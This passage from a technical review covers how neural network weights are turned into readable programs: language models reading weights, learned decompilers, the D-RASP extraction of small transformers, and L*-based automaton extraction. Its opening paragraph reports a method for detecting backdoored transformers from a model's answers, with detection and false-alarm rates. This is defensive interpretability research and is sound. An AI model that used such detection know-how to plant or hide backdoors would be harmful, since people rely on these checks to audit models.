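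The researchers then split the transformer's computation into five passes through the language model. Each pass handled one multiplication by a weight matrix, and ordinary code did the rest. Accuracy on unseen transformers rose to 99.0%. The language model could therefore extract the numbers it needed from trained weights, but it simulated the transformer without explaining how it worked.

In a second experiment, they trained a language model to answer fixed questions about a transformer, such as whether it had dead neurons. The training examples had deliberate faults but no backdoors. Suspicion scores based on the model's answers were still higher for a backdoored transformer than for a clean one about 93% of the time for a simple type of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four types, some designed to be hard to detect. At a setting that caught 94% of the simple backdoors, the method also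 flagged 20% of clean transformers.

### General language models as decompilers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of small networks without special training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) then tested whether language models could turn such weights into code.

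The main example was a plain feed-forward network, not a transformer, that Astra had written to play the video game Breakout. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each received the network's weights and the rules of the game. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Both wrote Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also produced exact translations of two networks that played badly, averaging scores of 14 and 1, compared with 503 for Astra's network. Knowing how to play Breakout well would not have been enough to reproduce those networks' flaws.

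But these networks resemble compiled ones. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network are non-zero, and many of those have values in the hundreds, so its neurons act as on-off switches. In a network trained by reinforcement learning for the same game, nearly all the weights are non-zero and their median size is 0.08.

Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games of their own and asked Astra what each network did. Astra usually recovered the layout of the board but missed most of the rules. For a Whac-A-Mole network, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player actually has to hit them with a separate action. The layout is easier to recover than the rules. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) showed that people can see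 it too in a heatmap of the first layer. Astra had no tools in this test and had to describe the networks instead of writing code, so the result isn't directly comparable with the exact translations. It does suggest that trained weights are still harder to read than orderly ones, even for much more capable readers.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) shows one way such readings can go wrong. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, without tools or class names. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a public dataset of vehicle and animal images, and Claude correctly named the dataset. Ahmed then reordered the network's outputs, which left its accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the group of vehicle outputs from the weights, but it interpreted the outputs using the dataset's standard order, which it knew from memory,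 so every class pair it interpreted was wrong.

### Speed, cost and checking

Once trained, a decompiler needs no hand analysis or example inputs. General language models don't need this training, and in the Breakout test they finished in about four and six minutes. Building a specialised decompiler takes a lot of computing. Baker used about 20,000 processor hours just to produce the compressed networks. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has roughly 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it reads. At that ratio, a decompiler for GPT-2 medium would need about 345 billion parameters.

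A decompiler can write a plausible program that doesn't match the weights, so its output also needs a separate check. In Thurnherr and Riesen's test, 18% of the outputs were valid programs that did the wrong thing, and nothing in the code shows the error. The model's stated confidence isn't a reliable check either. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights of game-playing networks, which destroys the information in them, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro still answered "Pac-Man" in seven of eight cases, with a median confidence of 80%.

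The simplest check is match accuracy. It works even when the source code is unknown, but it compares only the recovered program's outputs with the network's. For a network compiled by Tracr, an analyst can also compile the recovered program and compare the new weights with the original ones. This second check cannot be used for trained networks, because very different weights can implement the same program.

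## Ordinary small transformers decompiled into RASP programs

Learned decompilers work best on compiled weights, whereas Huang and colleagues start from ordinary networks. They take small transformers with GPT-2's architecture, rewrite the weights algebraically as a very large program, and then remove most of that program. The method doesn't require a second network trained to do the translation, or the restricted architecture of Transformer Programs. In a talk, they describe it as the first method, to their knowledge, that converts naturally trained transformers to RASP.

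The purpose of decompiling these transformers was to test a theory about length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. The theory links length generalisation to whether the task has a short RASP program. But a task can have a short program that the trained model doesn't use, and nobody could check whether a model used one until there was a way to extract programs from trained models.

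### The D-RASP language

The target language is Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP. Its select operation returns decimal scores instead of true-or-false values, and its aggregate operation passes those scores through a softmax, so D-RASP can represent the uneven attention of a real transformer exactly.

A program starts with two variables, token and pos. At each position, token is a list with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else, and pos marks the position in the same way. The program builds further variables with four operations:

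- **select** takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A, and gives each pair of positions the score q_i A k_jᵀ. A simpler version scores the keys alone.
- **aggregate** adds up the scores from one or more selects, applies the softmax over the positions so far, and averages a variable with the resulting weights.
- **element_wise_op** applies any function to the variables at each position separately.
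- **project** multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for every vocabulary item.

The program's prediction is the softmax of the summed projections. For tasks in which several next tokens can be correct, the program instead applies a sigmoid to each token's value separately.

### One head as four tables

The models in this study add a position vector to each token's embedding. Let t_i be the token variable at position i, p_i the pos variable, and W_P the matrix of position vectors. The stream then starts as t_i W_E + p_i W_P. If we fold the division by √d_head into W_QK, the attention score between positions i and j is

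(t_i W_E + p_i W_P) W_QK (t_j W_E + p_j W_P)ᵀ

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes one select:

| Query | Key | Matrix A | Example of a rule it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | token | W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ | attend to copies of the current token |
| token | pos | W_E W_QK W_Pᵀ | from a separator, attend to early positions |
| pos | token | W_P W_QK W_Eᵀ | from late positions, attend to a separator |
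| pos | pos | W_P W_QK W_Pᵀ | attend to the previous position |

The top row is the query-key table that Elhage and colleagues read in attention-only models. Their models kept position out of the stream, but here the head also copies position information, so it needs two aggregates, one to average token and one to average pos. If the head attends evenly to "a", "b" and "a", the averaged token variable is a histogram of the input, with 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b".

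A transformer with one layer and one head becomes the following program, which has 13 lines if each projection gets its own:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, token)
a2 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, pos)
m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
prediction = softmax(project(token) + project(pos)
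             + project(a1) + project(a2) + project(m))
```

### The linear layer-norm assumption and the theorem

This algebra works only if layer normalisation is linear. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can take the place of its divisor s with a negligible effect on the model's outputs:

γ(x − m)/s + β becomes γ′(x − m) + β

They call this the linear layer-norm assumption. It holds for only some trained models, so they test each one. They learn the constants by minimising the KL divergence from the original model, then check whether the altered model still matches it on at least 90% of inputs. They were encouraged by *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, which fine-tuned models to work without normalisation. Here, the linear version has to reproduce the original model, which stays unchanged.

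The theorem states that any GPT-2-style transformer that satisfies the assumption has a D-RASP program with exactly the same inputs and outputs, and that one can write this program from the weights. The proof goes up the layers one at a time, assuming that the stream entering each layer is a sum of variables, each multiplied by a known matrix. This is true at the first layer, where the variables are token and pos.

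1. The attention score is a product of two such sums, so it splits into one select for each pair of variables.
2. A head's output is a weighted average of the stream multiplied by W_VO. Averaging a sum gives the same result as averaging its terms and adding them up, so each variable gets its own aggregate, and W_VO joins the matrix in front of it.
3. The feed-forward layer becomes an element-wise operation that takes all the variables, rebuilds the stream from them, and applies the original function.

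The residual stream leaving the layer is then also a sum of variables with known matrices, so the same argument applies to the next layer. After the last layer, W_U turns each term into a projection.

Step 3 is less informative than the others because it wraps the feed-forward layer in a line of code without explaining what the layer does. The theorem guarantees that the program is equivalent to the model, but not that the program is readable.

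### Why the program grows so fast

Each head makes a new copy of every variable it reads and needs a select for every pair of variables. Huang and colleagues also count a separate feed-forward output for each variable, because they later try to split the feed-forward layers into functions of one input. With four heads, 2 variables become 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 after attention and 20 after the feed-forward layer, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by 10.

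| Layer (four heads) | Variables going in | Selects in this layer | Variables coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

Adding the aggregates, element-wise operations and projections brings the program for the four-layer model that finds the most frequent character to 16,201,616 lines. A one-layer model with four heads for the same task needs 56 lines. By the same count, a model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads would need more than 10³² lines.

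### Pruning and simplifying

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by pruning coarse units first and then finer ones. They start by treating the model as a graph in which each head and feed-forward layer connects to the later ones that take its output as input. Cutting one connection removes every line of the program whose path runs through it. They then expand the remaining graph into separate paths and prune those, and finally do the same for the pairs of variables inside each attention score.

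To cut a connection, they replace the signal on it with a learned constant vector, following the optimal ablation method of Li and Janson. The constant is the same at every position, so it can't carry information about the input. Each connection also has a trainable gate, and training minimises

KL divergence from the original model + λ × expected number of connections kept

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the model less closely. The researchers repeat the process for many values of λ and choose the shortest program that passes the 90% match threshold. They say they set this threshold by common sense.

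The next step tries to replace learned functions with simple ones from a library. For a feed-forward operation, the candidates include leaving the input unchanged, "hardening" it (setting the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0), and combining several variables into one. The researchers record 20,000 inputs and outputs, fit a matrix that maps the candidate's output to the original output, then substitute the candidate and measure the match. The library for select and project matrices contains rules such as "same token", "previous position", "every third position" and "attend to the separator". If no rule fits a matrix, they train its entries towards zeros and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

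Across the 22 published programs, library rules cover 34% of selects, 30% of projections and 19% of feed-forward operations, and people have to interpret the rest from heatmaps. For an unexplained feed-forward operation, the researchers follow its output along the surviving path to the logits or to an attention score and compare sample inputs with their effects. They criticise the common practice of multiplying a component's output directly by W_U, as in the logit lens. If the component mainly affects the prediction through a later head, the result shows a side effect and can lead to a false interpretation.

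### Copying a string without repeats

In this task, the model reads a string in which no token occurs twice, then a separator, and has to write the string again. The trained model has two layers with one head each. In condensed form, the extracted program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, previous position)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, same token)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
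prediction = softmax(project(a2, same token) + bias towards "end")
```

The first four lines form an induction head, with the previous token stored in a1. For the string 7, 3, 9 the variables are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| a1 | start | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 |
| a2 | | | | | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator |
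| Output | | | | | 7 | 3 | 9 | end |

At positions 5 and 6, the program retrieves the token that followed the current one in the original string. At the separator, a special rule retrieves the first token of the string. At position 7, the only match is the separator, so no ordinary token gets a high score. The bias therefore determines the prediction, and the program ends the output.

Every select and projection in this program has a library rule. The trained matrices already showed the same diagonal patterns, though less cleanly, before the rules replaced them, so the rules did not introduce the algorithm. Earlier theoretical work had proposed the same mechanism for this task.

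The example shows how a program differs from a circuit, which is what this kind of pruning usually produces. A circuit is a graph of the components and connections that matter for one kind of input, often with fixed positions. Here the matching token could be anywhere in the string, so a circuit with fixed positions would need connections from every position, and a longer string would need a different circuit. The program uses the same select wherever the matching token is, including in longer strings.

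### Brackets up to depth four

Here "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and at most four may be open at once. At each position the model has to mark which of "a", "b" and "end" may come next. The extracted program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(no selector, token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits = project(new_a1, same token)
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

Without a selector, the head attends evenly to everything so far, so a1 contains the share of positions taken by the start token, "a" and "b". Shares alone wouldn't reveal the depth, since a difference of one bracket matters less in a longer string. But the start token occurs exactly once, so dividing by its share turns the other shares back into counts. The element-wise operation compares the shares as follows:

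- "a" is allowed if share(a) − share(b) < 4 × share(start);
- "b" is allowed if share(a) > share(b);
- "end" is allowed if share(a) = share(b).

| String so far | Start | a | b | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a a b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | b |
| a a a a b b b b | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 | a, end |

The program matches the model on 99% of inputs. This is a strict test, because a match requires the two to agree on every token at every position. But no library rule fitted the element-wise operation, so Huang and colleagues worked out the three comparisons from samples of its inputs and outputs. The comparisons are therefore their interpretation of a learned function. After 150 tokens, one level of depth changes the difference in shares by only 1/151, and the samples don't show how far beyond that length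 the function would stay accurate.

Other depths gave messier programs. In the models for depths 2 and 12, the head gives "a" and "b" different weights, and later lines of the program correct for this. The depth-12 program has 14 lines.

### Which models the method could translate

The tests covered 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted a model as length-generalising if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. They tried 108 combinations of model size and training settings and kept the model that generalised best on each task, sometimes with a few others for comparison.

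| | Length-generalising | Of these, decompiled | Not length-generalising | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks were finding the most frequent character, two versions of binary majority, sorting, counting from one number to another, copying strings with no repeated token, copying strings with no repeated pair, and copying backwards. The other three were copying strings with repeats, parity (whether the number of 1s is even) and binary addition.

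Both models trained to find the most frequent character shrank to the same three-line program, which averages the tokens evenly, projects the resulting histogram onto the same tokens, and applies a softmax. The sorting model writes its answer one number at a time, so its single head only has to find the next number above the current one, rather than count smaller tokens as the textbook RASP program does. A feed-forward operation then sharpens the result.

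To see whether the programs depend on chance, the researchers trained ten models per task that differed only in their random seeds:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Distinct pruned graphs | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Binary majority | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
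| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interleaved majority | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the most-frequent-character task, seven different graphs yielded the same program. A program doesn't record which head or layer performs each step, so it can reveal that differently arranged models use the same algorithm. In the table, extraction failed for at least three models that generalised and succeeded for at least three that didn't.

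Training can also change the algorithm while accuracy stays the same. At an early checkpoint, one model trained to copy strings with no repeated pair matched the two tokens with separate selects. By the end of training, it first combined three tokens in a feed-forward layer.

### Short programs and length generalisation

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to handle longer ones. Later work made this proposal more precise with C-RASP, a version of RASP in which programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare weighted sums of these counts. For example, the depth rule for brackets tests whether the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s is below 4.

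A 2025 theory, summarised in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), guarantees length generalisation for tasks that C-RASP can express. The guarantee assumes an idealised learner, in which a series of transformers is trained on longer and longer inputs and eventually settles on one algorithm. Real training stops at some length, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP programs in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs have to be. For programs of depth 1, a bound on that length can be computed.

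*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a fast procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a regular language (one that a finite-state machine can recognise). In the paper's experiments, as the theory predicts, transformers generalised reliably to longer inputs on languages that C-RASP can express. On other regular languages, accuracy collapsed once inputs were slightly longer than those in training.

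All this evidence concerns tasks and scores, so a model could generalise for some other reason without implementing the short program. The extracted programs address this directly, because their parts come from the model's own weights. Huang and colleagues also prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no access to pos, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. The copying program uses pos, so it falls outside that form, but its "previous position" rule resembles the local rules that the 2025 theory allows for positions.

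The language {0,1,2}\*02\* seems to contradict the theory. The last symbol other than 2 has to be a 0, which C-RASP can't express, yet the model got 100% of the longest inputs right. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test set may have been too easy, since it contained longer strings but not the hard cases earlier researchers had designed for this language. Their decompilation method failed on the model, as the theory would suggest.

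### What a 90% match leaves open

A program can disagree with the model on one input in ten and still pass, and the disagreements might not be random. Test lengths in most tasks are spread evenly up to 150, so a program that matched the model on every input up to length 135 and on none beyond it would pass. Since the claim is about longer inputs, match accuracy for each range of lengths would be more informative than one average.

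Some published programs don't meet the threshold because the researchers apply it when they prune, then use separate limits, relative to the pruned program's score, when they replace matrices. At that later stage, one counting program fell from 94% to 86%, and one interleaved-majority program fell from 92% to 80%. For both tasks, a model with a different architecture gave a program that stayed above 90%.

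Library rules can also make a program better at the task without making it match the model much better. Replacing the learned matrices in the copying program with rules raised its task accuracy from 93% to 100% but its match accuracy only from 92% to 94%. The 94% is hard to explain because the original model got at least 99% right in every range of lengths, and two systems that are both right at least 99% of the time must agree at least 98% of the time. The researchers probably didn't measure all these scores under the same conditions.

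The extraction also creates parts of each program. The researchers train the constants for cut connections and normalisation, and when they split a feed-forward layer into functions of one input, they fit new functions to reproduce the model's outputs. A high match therefore partly reflects how well these new parts reproduce what they replaced. However, the results hardly depend on the pruning settings. For 10 of 21 models, every pruning run above 90% gave the same program, and for 17 the alternatives only added connections to the chosen graph or removed some. One would expect more variety if the extraction were inventing algorithms.

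### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues expected the method to fail on models that don't generalise. They argue that such models probably rely on rules of thumb that no short program captures, so a failed extraction is "an interesting scientific insight" about the model rather than a fault of the method. They acknowledge that the method could also miss a short program if it can't linearise normalisation or split the feed-forward layers, but they consider this uncommon.

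This is harder to accept for the formal languages, where extraction failed on five of the 14 models that generalised, even though all five scored 100% on the longest inputs. One of the five was trained on brackets with a maximum depth of 3, yet extraction worked for depths 2, 4 and 12. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-four rule gives a correct program for depth 3, so a short program exists. The trained model may use a different algorithm, or it may use this one in a way that depends on normalisation, but we can't tell which from the failure alone.

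A further check partly supports the researchers. They re-pruned the models that had failed the layer-norm assumption, this time with the original normalisation intact. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match, so normalisation was not the only obstacle. However, a simple algorithm spread across many components could also need many connections.

Some of the models that didn't generalise had never learned their task properly. On inputs of training length, the addition model was right only 50% of the time and the parity model 94%. A model that gets half its additions wrong is unlikely to contain a tidy program for addition, whether or not such programs are connected to length generalisation. However, one of the three formal languages counted as failures only just missed the threshold, reaching 88.3% on the longest inputs.

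The choice of test inputs also affects whether a model can be decompiled. Two thirds of them are longer than anything in training, so a program has to reproduce a model's erratic mistakes to match it if the model fails at those lengths. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest inputs, and repeated the first pruning stage on short inputs only. Three of them could then be decompiled, but the other three still had almost no match with the original model once normalisation was made linear.

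This weakens the link between generalisation and readability, since half of these models became readable within the range where they work. The researchers reply that programs limited to training lengths wouldn't explain why the models fail on longer inputs. That is true, but such programs could still describe how a model handles the inputs it was trained for. The three remaining models are better evidence for the researchers' view, because they solve the short inputs almost perfectly in a way the method can't express.

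### Older translations into logic

Theorists had already translated transformers into formal logics, including C-RASP itself and first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which can express statements such as "most positions contain an a". These translations establish what transformers can and can't compute, but they usually produce one formula for each dimension of the residual stream. A model with 256 dimensions gets at least 256 formulas, each describing a coordinate that may not represent anything.

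D-RASP absorbs those dimensions into matrices whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, so the program's length depends on the number of layers and heads but not the model's width. The model for the most frequent character has 256 dimensions and the one for binary majority has 16, yet the extracted programs are essentially the same.

Keeping the softmax can also greatly reduce the width needed. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem that a language has a C-RASP program of depth k exactly when a transformer of depth k with fixed numerical precision recognises it. But C-RASP programs correspond to attention that is spread evenly, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that C-RASP programs need exponentially more width than softmax attention on a task that requires looking something up by its content. It calls this a central limitation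 of C-RASP as a theory of transformers.

Copying is a lookup of this kind, and the extracted program does it with two selects. A counting program could instead keep a separate count for every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, but the 150 tokens in this task make 22,500 pairs.

### Limits of the method

The models have at most four layers and 256 dimensions, and each was trained on one exactly defined task. They use absolute positions, meaning each position has its own vector in the residual stream. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for it. Most recent language models encode position inside the attention step, so position would not be a separate term in the stream and the four-table split would need a different derivation.

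Absolute positions also limit the input lengths at which the programs describe the model. A learned matrix over positions has a fixed number of rows and is undefined beyond the last one. A rule such as "previous position" can be applied at any length, but past 150 tokens it describes an idealised algorithm rather than the model, which has no vectors for those positions.

The researchers don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, since its training text covers too many kinds of knowledge and behaviour. They think it might contain short subprograms for particular tasks, though they haven't tested this, and point to the induction heads in real language models, which do the same thing as the copying program. The project page, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' *Decompiling Transformers*, has an interactive browser where readers can compare shorter and longer versions of each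 extracted program and inspect the matrices behind every line.

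## State machines extracted from trained networks

A state machine is a more limited format than a RASP program, but a short computation can compare two state machines on every possible input, however long. To compare a RASP program with a textbook solution, an analyst usually runs both on many inputs. Researchers developed methods to extract state machines from recurrent networks and have since applied these methods to small transformers.

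### Finite automata and Moore machines

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set F of accepting states. It reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. The set of strings it accepts is its language, which is always regular. A Moore machine replaces F with an output function γ that gives each state a label. A deterministic finite automaton is therefore a Moore machine with two labels, "accept" and "reject".

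The language of repeated "01" contains the empty string, 01, 0101 and so on. Its smallest automaton has three states:

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | C | accept |
| B | C | A | reject |
| C | C | C | reject |

A string that reaches C can never become valid again. C is a reject state, which some papers call a garbage state.

### The L* algorithm, run on repeated "01"

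Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, avoids this difficulty by choosing its own examples. It works with a "teacher", any system that can respond to two kinds of query. A membership query submits a string and gets its label. An equivalence query submits an automaton and gets either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string that the automaton labels wrongly. L* finds the smallest automaton in time polynomial in its number of states.

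L* stores the labels in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a suffix, and each entry is the label of the two joined together. The upper rows represent states, and the lower rows extend each upper prefix by one symbol. The table is closed if every lower row equals some upper row, so that every transition leads to a known state. It is consistent if upper rows that are equal remain equal after any further symbol. For repeated "01", the run goes as follows:

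1. The table starts with the empty string as its only upper prefix and only suffix. The teacher accepts the empty string and rejects 0 and 1. No upper row says "reject", so L* promotes 0 to the upper part and queries 00 (reject) and 01 (accept).
2. The table is now closed and gives a hypothesis with two states. Both symbols lead from the accepting state to the rejecting one, where 0 stays and 1 leads back.
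3. L* submits this hypothesis, and the teacher returns 11, which the hypothesis wrongly accepts.
4. The hypothesis had treated 0 and 1 as the same state. Adding another 1 tells them apart, because 01 is valid and 11 is not, so L* adds "1" as a second column.
5. The row for 1 is now "reject, reject", which matches no upper row. L* promotes 1 and fills in the rest.

| Prefix | Label | Label after adding "1" | State |
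|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | A |
| 0 | reject | accept | B |
| 1 | reject | reject | C |
| 00 | reject | reject | C |
| 01 | accept | reject | A |
| 10 | reject | reject | C |
| 11 | reject | reject | C |

The first three rows are the states, and the last four, with the rows for 0 and 1, give the transitions. The second equivalence query confirms that this machine is correct. The whole run needed labels for only 11 different strings. The procedure is the same for a Moore machine, except that the entries can have more than two values. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) works through another short example, strings with an even number of a's and b's.

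### Dividing up a recurrent network's activations

A trained network can act as the teacher. A membership query only requires running the string through the network, but an equivalence query would require checking infinitely many strings. Testing random strings instead works poorly when the network and the hypothesized automaton rarely differ. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network's activations to search for counterexamples more efficiently.

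A recurrent network has a state vector that it updates with every symbol. The researchers divide the space of these vectors into regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a second, rougher machine. They then explore this machine and the L* hypothesis in parallel, shortest strings first, until they find one of two conflicts:

- **The network and the hypothesis label a string differently.** The string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise the hypothesis.
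- **Two strings reach the same region but different states of the hypothesis.** Since L* proposes only minimal machines, some suffix must separate those two states. The researchers add it to both strings and run them through the network. If the network contradicts the hypothesis, they have a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and they split it with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between groups of vectors.

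For example, suppose the hypothesis is the three-state machine above, but the vectors for 0 and 1 lie in the same region. The suffix "1" separates B from C, so the researchers test 01 and 11. If the network accepts 01 and rejects 11, the hypothesis is right about both, and the researchers need to split the region.

The search begins with the whole space as a single region. The first split cuts the space along several dimensions at once, so that the search doesn't end with a trivial machine, and each later split adds one region. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network labelled it. But agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network.

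The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each network trained on one of seven standard small languages. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered exactly the target language. An older method cuts every dimension in half, which divides even a 50-dimensional space into 2⁵⁰ regions. It had not finished on the random-automaton networks after 1,000 seconds, and its partial machines often had over 60,000 states.

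The search also found errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. However, Weiss and colleagues could not extract a good machine from this network. L* doesn't tolerate noise, so it keeps adding states to fit the network's irregular errors. After 178 seconds the hypothesis had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

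### Moore machines from one-layer transformers

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) apply this method to transformers with one layer, four heads and a 16-dimensional residual stream. A transformer has no state vector that it updates from one symbol to the next, so they use the activations just before the unembedding as the state. They chose these activations because the output is one simple step away from them, as it is from a recurrent network's state. Following a transition requires running the transformer again on the string with the next symbol added.

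The transformers learned to predict the target machine's state after each symbol. Other common training tasks, such as predicting which symbols may come next, also assign a label to each state, so Moore machines can represent them all. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. In the table's grid languages, 0 and 1 are steps in opposite directions along a corridor of two or three squares, and a step into a wall has no effect. The parity task is to determine whether the number of 1s is odd. The percentages are averages over three runs and cover the last ten positions of the test strings.

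| Language | Transformer correct | Machine agrees with transformer | Average length before an error | Exact target extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 59 | 2 of 3 |
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, two squares | 100% | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 77 | 3 of 3 |
| Repeated "01" | 99.6% | 99.6% | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth two | 100% | 100% | 45 | 3 of 3 |
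| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 17 | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene's method extracted the exact target machine in 19 of 21 runs, usually in a fraction of a second. They conclude that it recovers the right machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. But when the extracted machine is the target, its agreement with the transformer equals the transformer's accuracy, so the high agreement figures provide little evidence about faithfulness.

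Parity is a better test because the transformers fail on strings longer than those in training. Two of the three runs still gave the correct two-state machine, probably because the search examined only short strings, which the transformers handle correctly. On long strings, the machines agree with the transformers about half the time, no better than guessing between two states. They describe the task correctly but do not translate the models faithfully. In the third run, the search timed out and returned a large machine, which accounts for the slightly higher agreement.

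The bracket result shows a weakness in the accuracy measure. The transformers were always right at the last ten positions, but made their first error after 45 symbols on average. A string that has entered the reject state stays there, so the last positions may be easier than the middle ones.

### Two faults in earlier experiments

Some earlier studies trained transformers only on valid strings, much as language models learn from ordinary text. When Adriaensen and Maene did the same, the models never learned the reject state. For the language of strings containing only 1s, accuracy at the end of the test strings fell from 100% to 0%. The extracted machine, which matched the transformer at all of those positions, accepted every string because it had the target machine's single accepting state but no reject state.

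A model trained on a valid string also learns from each of its prefixes. For example, the string 0101 has the prefix 010, which isn't valid but can still become valid. A string that has entered the reject state can't become valid, so it never appears in training. Results hardly changed for the grid languages and Parity, which have no reject state.

Another common measure can hide this failure. In next-symbol prediction, the model marks which symbols may come next at each point in a string, including an end symbol. Sequence accuracy counts a string as accepted if the model marked every symbol in it as allowed and then allowed the end. If the model marks any symbol in the string as forbidden, the string counts as rejected, so later predictions do not affect the score.

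Consider a model that has learned the two-square grid instead of repeated "01". In the left square it allows 0 or the end, and in the right square it allows only 1. On the invalid string 101 it predicts:

| String so far | Model allows | Correct answer | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0, end | 0, end | 1 (forbidden) |
| 1 | 0, end | nothing | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | nothing | 1 |
| 101 | 0, end | nothing | |

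Three of the four predictions are wrong, but the string counts as correctly rejected because its first symbol was forbidden. This model would get a perfect sequence score on repeated "01" strings of any length. The argument doesn't show how many published results are affected, but the extracted machine would reveal the problem in each.

### Whether the transformer needs an imitator

At about the same time, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) took a different approach. According to Adriaensen and Maene, Zhang and colleagues regard transformers as inherently stateless, so they train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to that network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted machine reflects the recurrent network's internal states. They consider the extra network redundant, since a transformer that recognises a regular language must in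 effect compute the state reached by each string.

Both sides are partly right, because "state" can mean two things. In a recurrent network, the state vector determines everything the network will do next. The activations before a transformer's unembedding determine only the current output, and no later position reads them. Two strings could have identical activations there and still lead to different outputs after the same next symbol. Regions in this space can therefore help find counterexamples, but they don't show that the transformer moves from state to state.

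The state may still be recoverable from the activations. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports training a linear classifier to read the automaton's state from all of a transformer's layers. The transformers predicted symbols perfectly on two of three languages but reached at most 98.3% on the third, where the shortfall was clearer in the activations than in the prediction score. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

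Faithfulness depends more on which network labels the strings. In direct extraction, the transformer labels every string in the observation table and every counterexample. If the imitator labels them instead, any difference between the two networks carries over to the machine. Comparing the final machine with the transformer would reveal the difference, at least on the strings tested.

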